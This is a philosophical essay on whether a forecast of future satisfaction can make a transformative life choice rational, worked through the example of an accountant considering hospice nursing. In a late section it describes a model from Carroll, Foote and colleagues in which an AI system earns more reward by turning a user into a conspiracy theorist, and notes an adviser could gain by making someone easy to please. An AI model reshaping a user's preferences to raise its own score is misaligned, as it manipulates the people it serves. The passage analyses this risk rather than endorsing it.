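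Pantelis Analytis, Daniel Barkoczi and Stefan Herzog (2018), in *Social Learning Strategies for Matters of Taste*, used a large set of real ratings to simulate different ways of learning from others. People with plenty of experience did best by relying mainly on others who seemed to share their taste. People with little experience couldn't reliably identify those others, and did better by choosing whatever was most popular. How much experience people needed before relying on similar others worked better than following popularity depended partly on how mainstream their taste was. Ilan Yaniv and colleagues had examined the same two cues, similarity and majority opinion, in a 2011 paper on how people take advice about taste.

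By this standard Mara is a beginner, because she has had only one career and so has few reactions to careers to compare with anyone else's. She may know a nurse who shares her taste in films and novels, but she can't infer from that whether they would react alike to dying patients. If the simulations are a fair guide, she should give more weight to how nurses in general feel than to how one nurse who reminds her of herself feels.

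Recommender systems automate this kind of comparison. They predict what one person will like from patterns in many people's ratings of the same items. In *Making Sense of Recommendations*, Michael Yeomans and colleagues (2019) compared such a system with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. The system was more accurate than strangers, friends and even family members. People were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought they understood better how a person makes recommendations.

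This is an impressive result for a system that doesn't need to understand jokes, but it depended on conditions that Mara's adviser doesn't have. People can rate dozens of jokes in an afternoon, and hearing one rarely changes what they will find funny next. Nobody can try dozens of careers before choosing one and keep the same preferences while rating them all. Newer models don't remove this difficulty, and the digital twins built on them had trouble predicting even people's present evaluations.

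The distrust may depend on the task. In experiments published in 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. One task was to forecast how high songs would climb in the charts. But a chart position is a public fact, and people may be less willing to let an algorithm predict what they will enjoy, since Gilbert's participants were unwilling to let even another person do that.

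### Can imagination do better?

Some philosophers think Paul gives up on imagination too soon. Amy Kind argues in *What Imagination Teaches* (2020) that people can work towards an unfamiliar experience by combining and scaling up familiar ones. Samuel Zimmerman and Tomer Ullman treat unfamiliarity as a matter of degree. In their example, someone who has eaten many grapes can predict fairly well how much she will like a new variety, because she knows roughly how much grapes differ. She could also predict how much she will like durian by thinking about fruit in general, but her estimate would be vaguer because fruits differ more than grapes do.

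The answer may also depend on who is doing the imagining. The title of Nomy Arpaly's essay in the debate, *What Is It Like to Have a Crappy Imagination?*, suggests a possibility that Paul's examples tend to hide. If people vary in how well they can imagine other lives, one person may be able to picture a life that another can't.

Paul can reply, much as she did to Harman, that an experience isn't epistemically transformative for someone who can imagine it well enough to give it a value. This defends Paul's argument but is little help to someone making a decision, because she can't check beforehand how well she has imagined the experience. Mara may imagine nursing vividly and still not know whether she has imagined it accurately.

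The psychological evidence also creates a problem for both sides. Kind's method starts from familiar experiences, but the driving-test candidates who had failed before were no better at predicting how long their disappointment would last, even though they presumably knew what failing was like. So a person may imagine an experience accurately and still misjudge how much it will matter to her. The evidence is a problem for Paul's side because, if people misjudge even events they have been through, imagination is an unreliable guide to ordinary choices too, and transformative ones look less special.

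Suppose Mara's father died in a hospice and she sat with him for his last two weeks. She can draw on that experience to imagine working as a hospice nurse, but it comes from the death of one person she loved. A nurse sees many deaths, mostly of people she met recently, and goes home after each shift. Mara might overestimate the grief because she is thinking of her father, or underestimate the tiredness because she was there for only two weeks. A nurse who has done the job for years could correct both mistakes without knowing anything about Mara.

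## Can a reliable forecast make the choice rational?

Suppose the adviser has tracked down hundreds of hospice nurses, including those who quit, and has a good record with people like Mara. It can still tell her only how highly she would rate the life. By Paul's argument, Mara has to know what the life is like before she can value it, so the forecast helps only if the adviser's predicted rating can replace that knowledge.

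Nursing may also change what Mara cares about, but we can assume for now that it won't. She will then judge her life in five years by the standards she has today, so the 8, the 4 and the 6 are all on the same scale. That leaves what Villiger calls the value-ignorance objection, that Mara can't tell which option is better because she can't know what one of the outcomes is worth to her.

### How much trust the sum needs

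Let p be the probability that Mara would rate a nurse's life at 8, with a rating of 4 otherwise. The expected rating is 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. At the adviser's figure of 0.8, this gives 7.2, against 6 for staying an accountant. The two options tie when 4 + 4p = 6, or p = 0.5. Mara therefore only needs to think that nursing is more likely to work out than not, even if the adviser's 0.8 is inaccurate.

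How much she can doubt the adviser depends on what she would have believed without it. Suppose she would have put the chance of nursing working out at 0.2. She can then weight the adviser's 0.8 by her trust in it and give the remaining weight to her own 0.2.

| Trust in the adviser | Resulting probability of an 8 | Expected rating as a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 6.6 |
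| 50% | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 5.4 |
| None | 0.20 | 4.8 |

On these numbers, Mara should retrain if she trusts the adviser more than 50 per cent. If her own estimate had been 0.5, any trust in the adviser would have favoured nursing. But this calculation requires too little trust because it leaves out the fees, the lost salary and the years of training before the rating in year five. If she wants an improvement of at least half a point to make up for these, she needs a probability of 0.625. Starting from her own estimate of 0.2, she has to trust the adviser about 71 per cent to reach it.

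If Mara can't imagine the work, it isn't obvious where her own estimate should come from. Marcus Arvan's entry on transformative experiences in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes the philosopher Jennifer Carr's proposal that the chooser treat an unknown experience like an outcome she neither values nor disvalues. Since Mara is so contented, this would probably favour staying where she is until she had evidence for the alternative.

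The adviser could be wrong about the ratings as well as the probability. If the adviser overstates both nursing ratings by 1.2 points, nursing loses its advantage. An error about the bad outcome alone matters less. Even if Mara would rate that outcome 0 instead of 4, the expected rating for nursing is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which still beats 6. Paul was right that a chooser ordinarily needs to know how intense the delight or the disgust would be, but on a scale with a lowest rating, a high enough probability of success makes up for not knowing.

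Mara may also dislike risk. The sum gives a fall from 6 to 4 the same weight as a rise from 6 to 8. With an 80 per cent chance of the rise and a 20 per cent chance of the fall, staying is better only if she minds the fall more than four times as much as she welcomes the rise. Some people do feel that strongly about security, and they wouldn't be making a mistake if they stayed.

Moss thinks discounting a doubtful forecast isn't enough. She holds that people should act on a probability only if they know it, and her worry about groups means that Mara may not know the 0.8. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, rejects this reply, partly because it gives up much of what made Paul's challenge distinctive. That criticism seems fair, because a patient reading the results of a drug trial could have the same worry about groups, and it has nothing to do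 with what the drug feels like.

### Knowing how good something is without knowing what it is like

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) describes the best-known case against Paul's inference, a fairground attraction called the "Mystery Closet". Customers who enter it undergo an experience so rare that almost none of them will have had it before. Entry is free, and thousands have gone in, all of whom say they greatly valued the experience. A newcomer has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would be glad she went in, so it would be rational for her to go.

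The closet, like Paul's duplicate, separates what an experience is like from what it is worth to someone. Sugar might taste the same to two people who disagree about whether they prefer it to salt. Most of us have never spent a year in solitary confinement, but we can still judge that it would be terrible.

Dougherty and colleagues add behaviour and resemblance to testimony as kinds of evidence. Anyone watching a dog chase seagulls can see from its behaviour that it is enjoying itself, though nobody knows what it is like to be a dog. Someone who has hated anchovies and soy sauce can expect, by resemblance, to hate Vegemite once she learns that it is intensely salty and savoury. Zimmerman and Ullman's grape example also uses resemblance.

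In *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, Nathaniel Sharadin makes the argument from resemblance more systematic. Sharadin holds that what an experience is like depends on its other features and on what the person is like, and that she can find out about both in advance. For example, parents lose sleep and money, and the Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that philosophy graduate students already know what it is like to be short of both.

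If Mara has worked nights before, she can use the same method to judge the shift pattern, but perhaps not to judge what sitting with the dying would be like. The adviser's forecast doesn't have this limit because it doesn't depend on her recognising anything.

Richard Pettigrew proposes that decision theory treat uncertainty about one's own values like uncertainty about the world, such as whether an adoption agency will accept an applicant. Instead of one outcome, "I become a parent", whose value the chooser doesn't know, she lists several: "I become a parent and value it at 10", "... at 3" and "... at −12". She knows the value of each because the description includes it. She doesn't know which description is true, but she can give each a probability and calculate expected value as usual.

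In his example, 10 per cent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at −12. For someone who takes these shares as her own chances and is certain that the agency will accept her, the expected value of applying is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. So although 70 per cent of parents are glad to be parents, she shouldn't apply if she values staying childless at 0. Mara's forecast already has this form, with two possible values instead of three.

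Pettigrew's method assumes that the chooser is uncertain about a value that already exists. In her 2014 talk, Paul said that for someone who has never eaten durian, the utility of tasting it is in a certain sense not defined. If that were literally true, no adviser could predict it, however good its data. But Pettigrew points out that Paul's argument is explicitly about what the chooser can know, and nothing in it shows that the value doesn't exist yet. As long as Mara's standards stay fixed, there seems to be a fact about how highly she would rate nursing, even though she doesn't know it.

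Sometimes a chooser needs hardly any information about the new life. McKinnon, whose 2015 paper the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, considers someone deciding whether to transition. Many trans people suffer severe depression before transitioning and are at risk of suicide. Such a person may not know what life afterwards will be like, but the alternative is bad enough to make transitioning rational. Similarly, if Mara rated her life as an accountant at 2 instead of 6, even the worse nursing outcome would be an improvement, and she could ignore the probabilities. But in the example she is happy as an accountant, so this reasoning doesn't apply to her.

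Paul's original argument may also prove too much. If a person can't give a value to any outcome that includes a radically new experience, she can't calculate the expected value of any action that might lead to one. Dougherty and colleagues give the example of being asked on a date. Accepting might lead, years later, to parenthood, so the argument implies that no one could rationally decide whether to accept.

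Paul has since narrowed her claim to high-stakes choices. She also told the three philosophers that it can be rational to rely on testimony in simple cases, such as the closet or a durian that half of people quite like and half find slightly nauseating. She thinks real transformative choices are harder because people disagree widely about the value of the same outcome.

They do disagree, but Dougherty and colleagues reply that this is a different kind of ignorance. A person may not know what an experience is like, or she may not know which of several experiences she will have. Someone under a grey sky doesn't know whether she will walk home wet or dry, though she knows what both are like. Decision theory is designed for this second kind of ignorance, and most of what worries prospective parents seems to be of that kind.

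It can still be hard to settle on a probability. Dougherty and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody can say exactly how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. In such cases, some philosophers allow a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the adviser's evidence supports anything from 0.6 to 0.9, Mara's expected rating as a nurse is between 6.4 and 7.6, which is always above 6, so retraining is the better choice. If it supports anything from 0.4 to 0.9, her expected rating is between 5.6 and 7.6, which could be below or above 6, so the comparison doesn't settle whether to retrain. She would then have a real problem, but an investor with poor data has the same one.

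### Green will be his favourite colour

Paul returned to expert advice in *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), answering an essay by Paul Bloom that defended listening to the science of happiness. She agrees that people should listen to it. She says expert advice solves the problem of the missing value "in one sense", because it gives people information about values that they can't get for themselves. This is a large concession, since her 2015 paper had set the perfect duplicate aside as science fiction, and she now allows that ordinary expertise can provide part of what the duplicate would.

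She then explains that a forecast still doesn't teach someone what an experience is like. A man who has been blind from birth gets around well and is considering an operation that would give him sight. Paul can tell him that green will be his favourite colour, but this doesn't teach him what seeing green is like. Likewise, someone can tell a woman that she will be happier as a mother, but she still won't know what being a mother is like.

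That is true, but Paul's critics never denied it. The example also makes advice look less useful than it can be, because learning that he will prefer green to other colours doesn't help the man judge whether sight is worth having. A forecast more like Mara's would be that he would rate his life at 8 with sight and at 6 without it, which bears directly on whether he should have the operation.

Paul does offer a reason for wanting more than the number. Even someone who will be happier overall has to give up things she cares about, and Paul thinks that knowing the nature of the new life can help her understand why she is willing to do so. The man who gains sight will probably get around less well at first, since he has spent a lifetime perfecting other skills, and his relationships with his wife and children may change. A woman who has a child may earn less and advance more slowly at work.

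A good forecast would already account for what Mara would give up. If her 8 is a rating of her whole life, it reflects the evenings she would lose to late shifts. The adviser can tell her that nursing would be worth those evenings, but she can't see for herself what would make up for them. It must be uncomfortable to explain such a decision to her family, or to herself at the end of a bad week. But people accept painful treatment because a doctor predicts they will be glad of it, often with little idea of what recovery will feel like, and nobody thinks them irrational. Mara can likewise have good reason to believe that nursing would be worth the lost evenings without understanding why.

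The rating might also leave out things Mara cares about. She may have promised her business partner to stay until he retires, or believe that the dying need her more than her clients do. Neither has to affect how satisfied she feels, so she would have to weigh them separately. Villiger defends Paul against critics who think such considerations can settle the matter without any knowledge of subjective value. He argues that an unknown subjective value might always be large enough to outweigh them. If he is right, a forecast becomes more useful, since it gives Mara an idea of how large that value is likely to be.

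### Must Mara assign the value herself?

Paul also has an objection that no improvement in the forecast would answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she replied to her critics in 2015 that the chooser must assign the value herself. McQueen (2017) explains in *Choosing to be changed* that, for Paul, the value comes from the person's own experience, and they can't infer it from features of the world.

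Paul could mean that the value must reflect only Mara's preferences. An adviser that told her to retrain because the average nurse is happy, or because the country is short of nurses, would fail that test. Mara's adviser passes because it predicts how she would rate the outcome by her own standards. Alternatively, Paul could mean that Mara must arrive at the value by imagining life as a nurse, in which case even a perfect forecast would fail.

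Deliberation can be first-personal because it aims at satisfying the person's own desires, or because she conducts it by imagining herself in the outcome. Dougherty and colleagues think Paul's objection gets its appeal from conflating the two. They accept that the first may matter for making a choice her own, but see no reason why the second should, since it concerns only where she gets her evidence.

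The disagreement is clearest in a case of Paul's. Anne has always thought that a child would make her miserable, but she decides to have one simply because she knows it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre and says Anne is ignoring her own preferences. Dougherty and colleagues disagree. They argue that Anne's utility depends on whether her preferences are satisfied, so she has learned that a child would satisfy them and has changed her mind about what would make her happy.

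Their answer is convincing as long as Anne's preferences stay the same. Paul's description probably seems disturbing because readers suspect that motherhood would give Anne new preferences and then satisfy those, which is a separate problem.

Paul might still say that a choice made this way isn't rational, because rationality concerns how a person deliberates as well as what she picks. Pettigrew illustrates the distinction with a man who hates getting wet and takes an umbrella when rain is likely, but only because he always copies Mary Poppins. He is rational if decision theory applies only to choices, but not if it also applies to the reasoning behind them, because he would have taken the umbrella even in a drought.

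Mara does better than this, because she compares 7.2 with 6, chooses the higher figure, and would choose differently if the numbers changed. Her reasoning satisfies even the stricter version of the theory, which requires her to use her probabilities and values but doesn't require them to come from imagination.

Villiger explains that, on Paul's view, a choice would be inauthentic even if the person miraculously knew the subjective value of the outcome without having simulated it. She would have all the correct information she needs to work out which option is better, so whatever she lacks must be something else.

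A rational person should use the best evidence she can get, and the studies of surrogation suggest that imagination is often not an especially accurate way to predict satisfaction. Villiger also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This is some comfort to people who rely on imagination, but it gives them no reason to prefer imagination to a good forecast.

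Much of Paul's writing suggests that she regards the demand as a separate ideal. In *Becoming a Vampire* she accepts that people can decide using impersonal facts about how others respond, but finds this unsatisfying. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics interprets her as saying that statistics can make a transformative choice objectively rational, and that the difficulty comes from an ideal of authenticity that many people share, at least in modern Western cultures. *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), a critical notice of her book, likewise restricts her conclusion to people who accept what she sees as a cultural paradigm of rational decision-making. That paradigm may not even describe how such people choose. The encyclopedia mentions an empirical study by Reuter and Messerli that found that subjective value plays only a minor role in decisions.

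But Paul doesn't always distinguish the two. In her reply to Bloom, she writes of a kind of authenticity that rational decision-making "requires of us" in transformative choices. If she means this literally, Mara would be irrational to act on a perfect forecast, and so would the Mystery Closet's customers, unless Paul can explain why higher stakes change what counts as good evidence. Higher stakes are a reason to check a forecast more carefully, but they don't seem to be a reason to prefer one's own guess to someone else's better estimate.

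A reliable forecast can make Mara's choice rational, provided her standards stay fixed and the rating covers most of what she cares about. Whether the choice is also authentic depends on what authenticity requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

Mara can also adjust the adviser's number in light of her own past. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, the philosopher John Collins suggests that people can learn from earlier upheavals how they tend to react to new ones. Someone who has disliked every radical change in her way of life, both beforehand and afterwards, has evidence that she would dislike the next. If Mara has moved cities twice and been miserable for years both times, she might cut the 0.8 to 0.6. Her expected rating as a nurse would then be 6.4, which is still above 6, but by less than the half point she wanted for the trouble of retraining.

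## Whose preferences should count, yours now or yours afterwards?

The calculations for Mara have so far assumed that nursing wouldn't change her standards. If it does, the 8 in her forecast will be a rating by standards she doesn't hold today. Suppose the adviser gives her two figures for nursing. The life would rate 7.2 on average by the standards she would have after five years in the hospice, but only 3 by her present standards, which favour free evenings, a good salary and work that comes out exactly right. Accountancy wouldn't change her, so staying rates 6 both now and in five years. Mara believes all of this and still can't tell what to do, because nursing rates higher than staying by her later standards and much lower by her present ones.

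People often settle such a question by telling themselves "I'll be glad I did it".

### When future gladness is a reason

Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, asks when expecting to be glad you did something is a good reason to do it. One evening, while deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, she realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. That seems sensible. But suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a baby. She knows that she would love the child and be glad she had it, so she concludes that she should conceive now. Her conclusion is bad, even though her premise is probably as true as Harman's was.

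Harman traces both arguments to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires: if a person can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference for something later, she should prefer it now, provided she won't be worse informed or a worse judge by then. A similar rule is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs are meant to be true and the truth won't change in the meantime. If Mara knows that tomorrow, with more evidence, she will reasonably be 90 per cent sure of rain at the weekend, she may as well be 90 per cent sure today.

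Coming to love someone can change what it is reasonable to prefer. Once the girl has a son, she loves him in particular and reasonably prefers a world with him in it, even if she accepts that it would have been better to wait. Before she conceives, she has no son to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason. Her later gladness, though entirely reasonable, therefore wouldn't justify having the baby.

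If the girl waits, she will presumably love a later child and be glad she waited. Harman still thinks conceiving now would be unreasonable, because the girl's life would go so much better if she waited. Harman also denies that people should simply pick the option they would be gladder about. In her example, Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would be more intensely glad of that child than of a prudent decision not to have one, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence does.

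On Harman's account, gladness is good evidence when whatever makes the option better will also make the person glad. Someone who finishes a paper, for example, would be glad because finishing it was the better choice. Gladness is not good evidence if it would be unreasonable or rest on misleading information. Nor is it good evidence if it would come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Harman describes a man who is considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. He expects to become tougher and more respectful of authority, and to approve of the change. She thinks even he reasons badly if he joins because he will be glad he did.

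Mara's decision resembles his. In year five she may be glad because the work is worth doing, or because she is fond of her colleagues and can no longer picture herself as an accountant. A rating of 8 fits either explanation. The reports behind the forecast are ambiguous in the same way. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman can rationally rely on what others say about the value of motherhood. She also considers the objection that parents who praise it may be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist.

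### Lobotomies, vampires and a boring father

Paul's more general reason for distrusting later approval is that if an experience itself makes people happy that they had it, there is no independent way to tell whether it was right for them. She gives the example of frontal lobotomy. Everyone who has had one, she says, seems very happy afterwards, and experts would predict the same for the next patient, yet nobody would think this a good reason to have one. Many real patients fared terribly, but her argument requires only an operation that reliably produces contentment.

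In Paul's vampire example, the chooser's friends have become vampires and love it. The chooser isn't a vampire, and she may see no reason to care what she would enjoy as one. She can turn the offer down without being confused about her own good. Paul says the same of women who accept that motherhood would make them happier but still choose not to have children.

This shows that approval can be worthless as evidence, but not that it always is when the experience produced it. A good education also changes people's tastes in ways that make them glad of it. Contentment after a lobotomy isn't evidence of a good life because it would follow however poor the life was. Mara's forecast is different. One in five retrained accountants ends up rating life at 4, so contentment evidently isn't automatic, and an 8 is some evidence that nursing suited that person. It isn't evidence that the work met her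 old standards, because nursing may have changed her standards more than it changed other people's.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. Unlike Paul's choosers, he had foreseen the change correctly. He also had a second-order preference, a preference about what to prefer. He had not wanted to become someone who liked that sort of life, but afterwards he approved of being that person. Ullmann-Margalit asks whether he chose rightly, then asks who is putting the question and on whose behalf, but does not answer.

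Most people would probably say it turned out fine for him. They wouldn't say the same of the lobotomy patient, even though both are happy now and might have been appalled beforehand.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew (2018) proposes a compromise between a person's earlier and later selves in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He was deciding whether to adopt a child, and had seen his friends' values change when they became parents. He treats a person as a kind of corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive and should decide on behalf of them all.

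To compare two options, the person choosing considers the life each would lead to and how highly each of her selves in that life would value it. She multiplies each value by a weight for that self, with the weights for each life summing to 1, and adds the results. She uses only her present beliefs about what is likely, because all her selves want their beliefs to be true, whereas they may want quite different things from life.

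Leaving aside Mara's past for now, let w be the weight she gives to herself as a nurse in five years. Her present self then has a weight of 1 − w, and the value of nursing is 3(1 − w) + 7.2w, or 3 + 4.2w. Staying is worth 6 whatever the weights, since she values it at 6 both now and later. She should retrain only if 3 + 4.2w is more than 6, which requires w to be more than about 0.71. If she weighted the two selves equally, nursing would be worth 5.1 and she would stay.

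The same method works for any change that a person dislikes beforehand and would approve of afterwards. If she values her current life at n, and values the new one at m now and at k later, the change is favoured only if her later self gets a weight of more than (n − m)/(k − m). Suppose Mara rates life after a lobotomy at 0 today and would rate it at 10 after the operation.

| New life | Her rating of it now | Her rating of it later | Weight the later self needs |
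|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing, as forecast | 3 | 7.2 | 0.71 |
| Nursing, if she came to adore it | 3 | 10 | 0.43 |
| Life after a lobotomy | 0 | 10 | 0.60 |

If Mara gave every later self a weight of 0.65, she would turn down the hospice and have the lobotomy. So she can't use the arithmetic to tell a good change from a bad one, and the result depends heavily on how she sets the weights.

Treating all selves equally seems fair, but the result then depends on how many of them she counts. Suppose she counts one self per year and has twenty working years ahead of her, and that she would value nursing at 7.2 in each of them. The later selves then have 20/21 of the weight, about 0.95, and she should retrain. If she also counts twenty past years, in which she would have given nursing a 3 and accountancy a 6, the later selves' share falls to 20/41, about 0.49, and she should stay. Pettigrew thinks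 past selves can deserve some weight, particularly if the present self benefits from sacrifices they made.

Pettigrew rejects equal weights as a general rule because they make it too easy to abandon one's values. For example, someone in an oppressive society might either campaign for a small improvement or learn to like things as they are. She values the society at 2 as it stands and at 3 with the improvement, but if she adapted, she would come to value it unimproved at 9. If one past, one present and one future self count equally, campaigning is worth 3 and adapting is worth (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3. Under equal weights, she should therefore adapt to the oppression, a conclusion Pettigrew finds monstrous.

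One remedy Pettigrew considers is to give no weight to selves with impermissible values, such as approval of oppression. This doesn't cover people who merely sell out, so he also suggests giving a self less weight the further its values are from those of the present self. That would probably stop Mara from having the lobotomy. But it might also keep her out of the hospice, and he admits the difficulty in a post on OUPblog. Someone who discounts distant selves may never choose anything that would greatly change her values, even if she thinks the new values perfectly reasonable.

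### Can two selves use the same scale?

Like the original comparison of 7.2 with 6, Pettigrew's sum works only if Mara the accountant and Mara the nurse use the same scale. In 2015, the philosopher R. A. Briggs raised this problem for different selves of one person. Economists have long faced it when comparing different people.

Pettigrew answers that the strength of a desire is a real feature of someone's mind, which affects how disappointed she is when she doesn't get what she wants and how much she will risk to get it. Within a single self, we can measure it with gambles. Suppose Mara equally likes a quiet weekend for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of her best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of her worst. The weekend then lies 70 per cent of the way from worst to best on her scale.

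Measuring two selves' values on one scale requires two points at which they value something equally, just as two matching readings are enough to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Economists have proposed several ways to find such points between people. Pettigrew thinks none of them works for changing selves, though he defends a similar method. Even a method that works in principle may be too imprecise for Mara, since an error of 1.2 points would leave the two careers tied even if she gave her later self all the weight.

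The comparison with a corporation also seems strained. The members of a real committee exist however the vote goes, but Mara the nurse will exist only if Mara chooses nursing. If she stays an accountant, there will be no disappointed nurse to object. Still, she can't ignore her later values entirely. In the blog post, Pettigrew gives the example of a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid when he turns eighty. He loves the place now and would pay a high price for the pass if only his present values counted, but he probably won't enjoy it at eighty.

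### Glad either way, or sorry either way

Pettigrew compares how highly Mara would value nursing as a nurse with how highly she would value accountancy as an accountant, and he also takes her present values into account. His sum leaves out what she would think of accountancy if she were a nurse. If Mara chooses nursing because "I'll be glad I did it", she is comparing both careers from the nurse's point of view, and he thinks this is the wrong comparison.

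He illustrates the difference with two imaginary pills. The first makes people love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The second makes them hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less. A cafeteria serves the first pill with sorbet and the second with ice cream. Whichever menu a diner picks, she will prefer the ice cream, so she will be sorry if she picked the sorbet and glad if she picked the ice cream. But she should obviously pick the sorbet, because she would love what she eats.

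Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call a decision self-reinforcing if making it will lead the person to think it was best, and self-frustrating if it will lead her to think it was worst. In Krister Bykvist's example of a self-frustrating case, a woman knows she will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she doesn't. Such cases look paradoxical if people should follow their later preferences between the options. Pettigrew thinks they pose no special problem, since those preferences don't enter the sum. On his view, the woman should consider how good marriage would be for her as a wife, how good single life would be for her as a single woman, and what she values now.

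He concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is always deeply mistaken. That seems too harsh on Harman, who treats gladness only as a sign that an option is better, just as a full restaurant can be a sign of good food even though people don't go there for the crowd. But Mara's adviser should take the pill example seriously. If it tells her only that she would be glad she had retrained, she still doesn't know how good either life would be.

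### Which Mara should the adviser serve?

A nudge steers people towards an option without forbidding the others or making them much harder to choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, defend nudges that make people better off as judged by themselves. This standard works well enough for pensions and canteen menus. Ullmann-Margalit remarks that institutions could steer big decisions too, for example by encouraging lawyers to go into legal aid instead of corporate work. A young lawyer might come to endorse either career after a few years in it. If so, the same defence would apply to a nudge in either direction, and the person nudging could pick whichever suited him.

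Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) examines the argument "you'll be glad I did it", which people use when they decide for someone else. Her most disturbing example is an old French circus clown who spoke gratefully on television of his father, who had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, but that wouldn't have justified what he did.

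Howard finds the same fault in a more disputed case of Harman's, in which parents decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. Harman thinks parents who refuse would later be reasonably glad, but that they should choose the implant because hearing is better for the child. Howard doubts hearing is better. She objects instead that the parents consider only the gladness that would follow from one choice. Parents who chose the implant could justify themselves in the same way. In her view, the child's future attitudes can help to justify a decision, but only if the parents consider his attitudes in every relevant future.

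By this standard, Mara's adviser has told her half of what she needs to know. She is a contented accountant and will probably be glad she stayed one if she does. Once the adviser tells her this too, it can't recommend nursing merely because she would be glad she chose it.

Which self the adviser serves also affects what it will recommend. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of AI systems whose actions can change the preferences of the person they serve. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first one scores minus 100 by Bob's current preferences, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores 100. If the system scores every step by what Bob wants at that moment, it does best over three or more steps by converting him.

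Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences prevents this only if he starts out sensible. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system scores highest by keeping him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count. Each either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. An adviser that maximised Mara's later ratings would have a similar incentive to find her a life that made her easy to please. If it judged options only by her present standards, it would never suggest the hospice.

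People sometimes ask an adviser to side with their present self against a later one. Pettigrew retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to cancel it, even if he begs her to when he is older. He later grows conservative and begs her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, and that the older man can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order a burger. Alice's assistant has her earlier instruction to go on, but Mara has never told her adviser which of her selves to protect.

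### Growth or corruption?

Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's case can look quite different if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. Suppose the system introduces him to something worthwhile that he dislikes at first but later loves. Many people would call that helping him. To distinguish growth from corruption, we therefore need to know more than his preferences before and after, including more about what changed and how.

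It might matter whether the person wanted the change beforehand. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less. If he became more playful by spending time with a friend, it seems natural to call that growth. Most people don't want a lobotomy, so this criterion usually excludes it. But someone in despair might want one badly, and that wouldn't make the result growth. The criterion also rules out counting the boring father's change as growth, since he had specifically not wanted it.

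Excluding impermissible values doesn't help with the lobotomy either, since being content isn't wicked. A better criterion is whether the person can still judge her life as well as before, which Harman builds into Reflection for Desires. The lobotomy fails this test because it damages the ability that would make the patient's approval worth having. The father's judgment is presumably intact, but so is that of the fourteen-year-old once she is a mother, and of the nobleman once he is conservative. Intact judgment therefore can't be sufficient for growth, though it may be necessary.

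We could also ask what the later person would be glad about, and whether the earlier one could see any value in it. The lobotomy patient could point only to feeling content, while the father could point to his child, and even a man who dreads dull conversation can see why someone might care about a child. This test fits Harman's explanation of why gladness is sometimes good evidence, and it gives the right answer in both cases. It works less well for the vampires, whose pleasures may mean nothing to a human. It also works less well for the nobleman, who might say that he wants to provide for his family, which his younger self would understand but still call a betrayal.

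For Mara, this means asking the adviser why she would give nursing an 8. The answer might be that she would stop comparing her life with anyone else's, which would give her little help in deciding. Or it might be that she would become good at noticing when a patient was in pain and too polite to say so. She can already see the value of that as an accountant, and she could count it in favour of nursing even if she gave no weight to being glad in five years.

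## What if the forecast causes the preference it predicts?

The calculations so far have left out any effect the forecast itself might have on Mara's preferences. But Mara will hear the forecast five years before she rates her life, and she may give nursing an 8 partly because an adviser she trusted told her she would. A self-fulfilling forecast comes true at least partly because someone made it known. One example from the sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, is a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail.

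Mara's forecast could help to bring about the 8 in three ways:

- It could get her to make the choice. She had never considered nursing until the adviser suggested it.
- It could change what she expects, and so how she feels. If she expects to love the work, she may sleep better before her first shift and take on harder patients sooner.
- It could change how she interprets her life afterwards. After a terrible week, a nurse who expects an 8 may think she is still learning, while a nurse who expects a 3 may take the same week as proof that she made a mistake.

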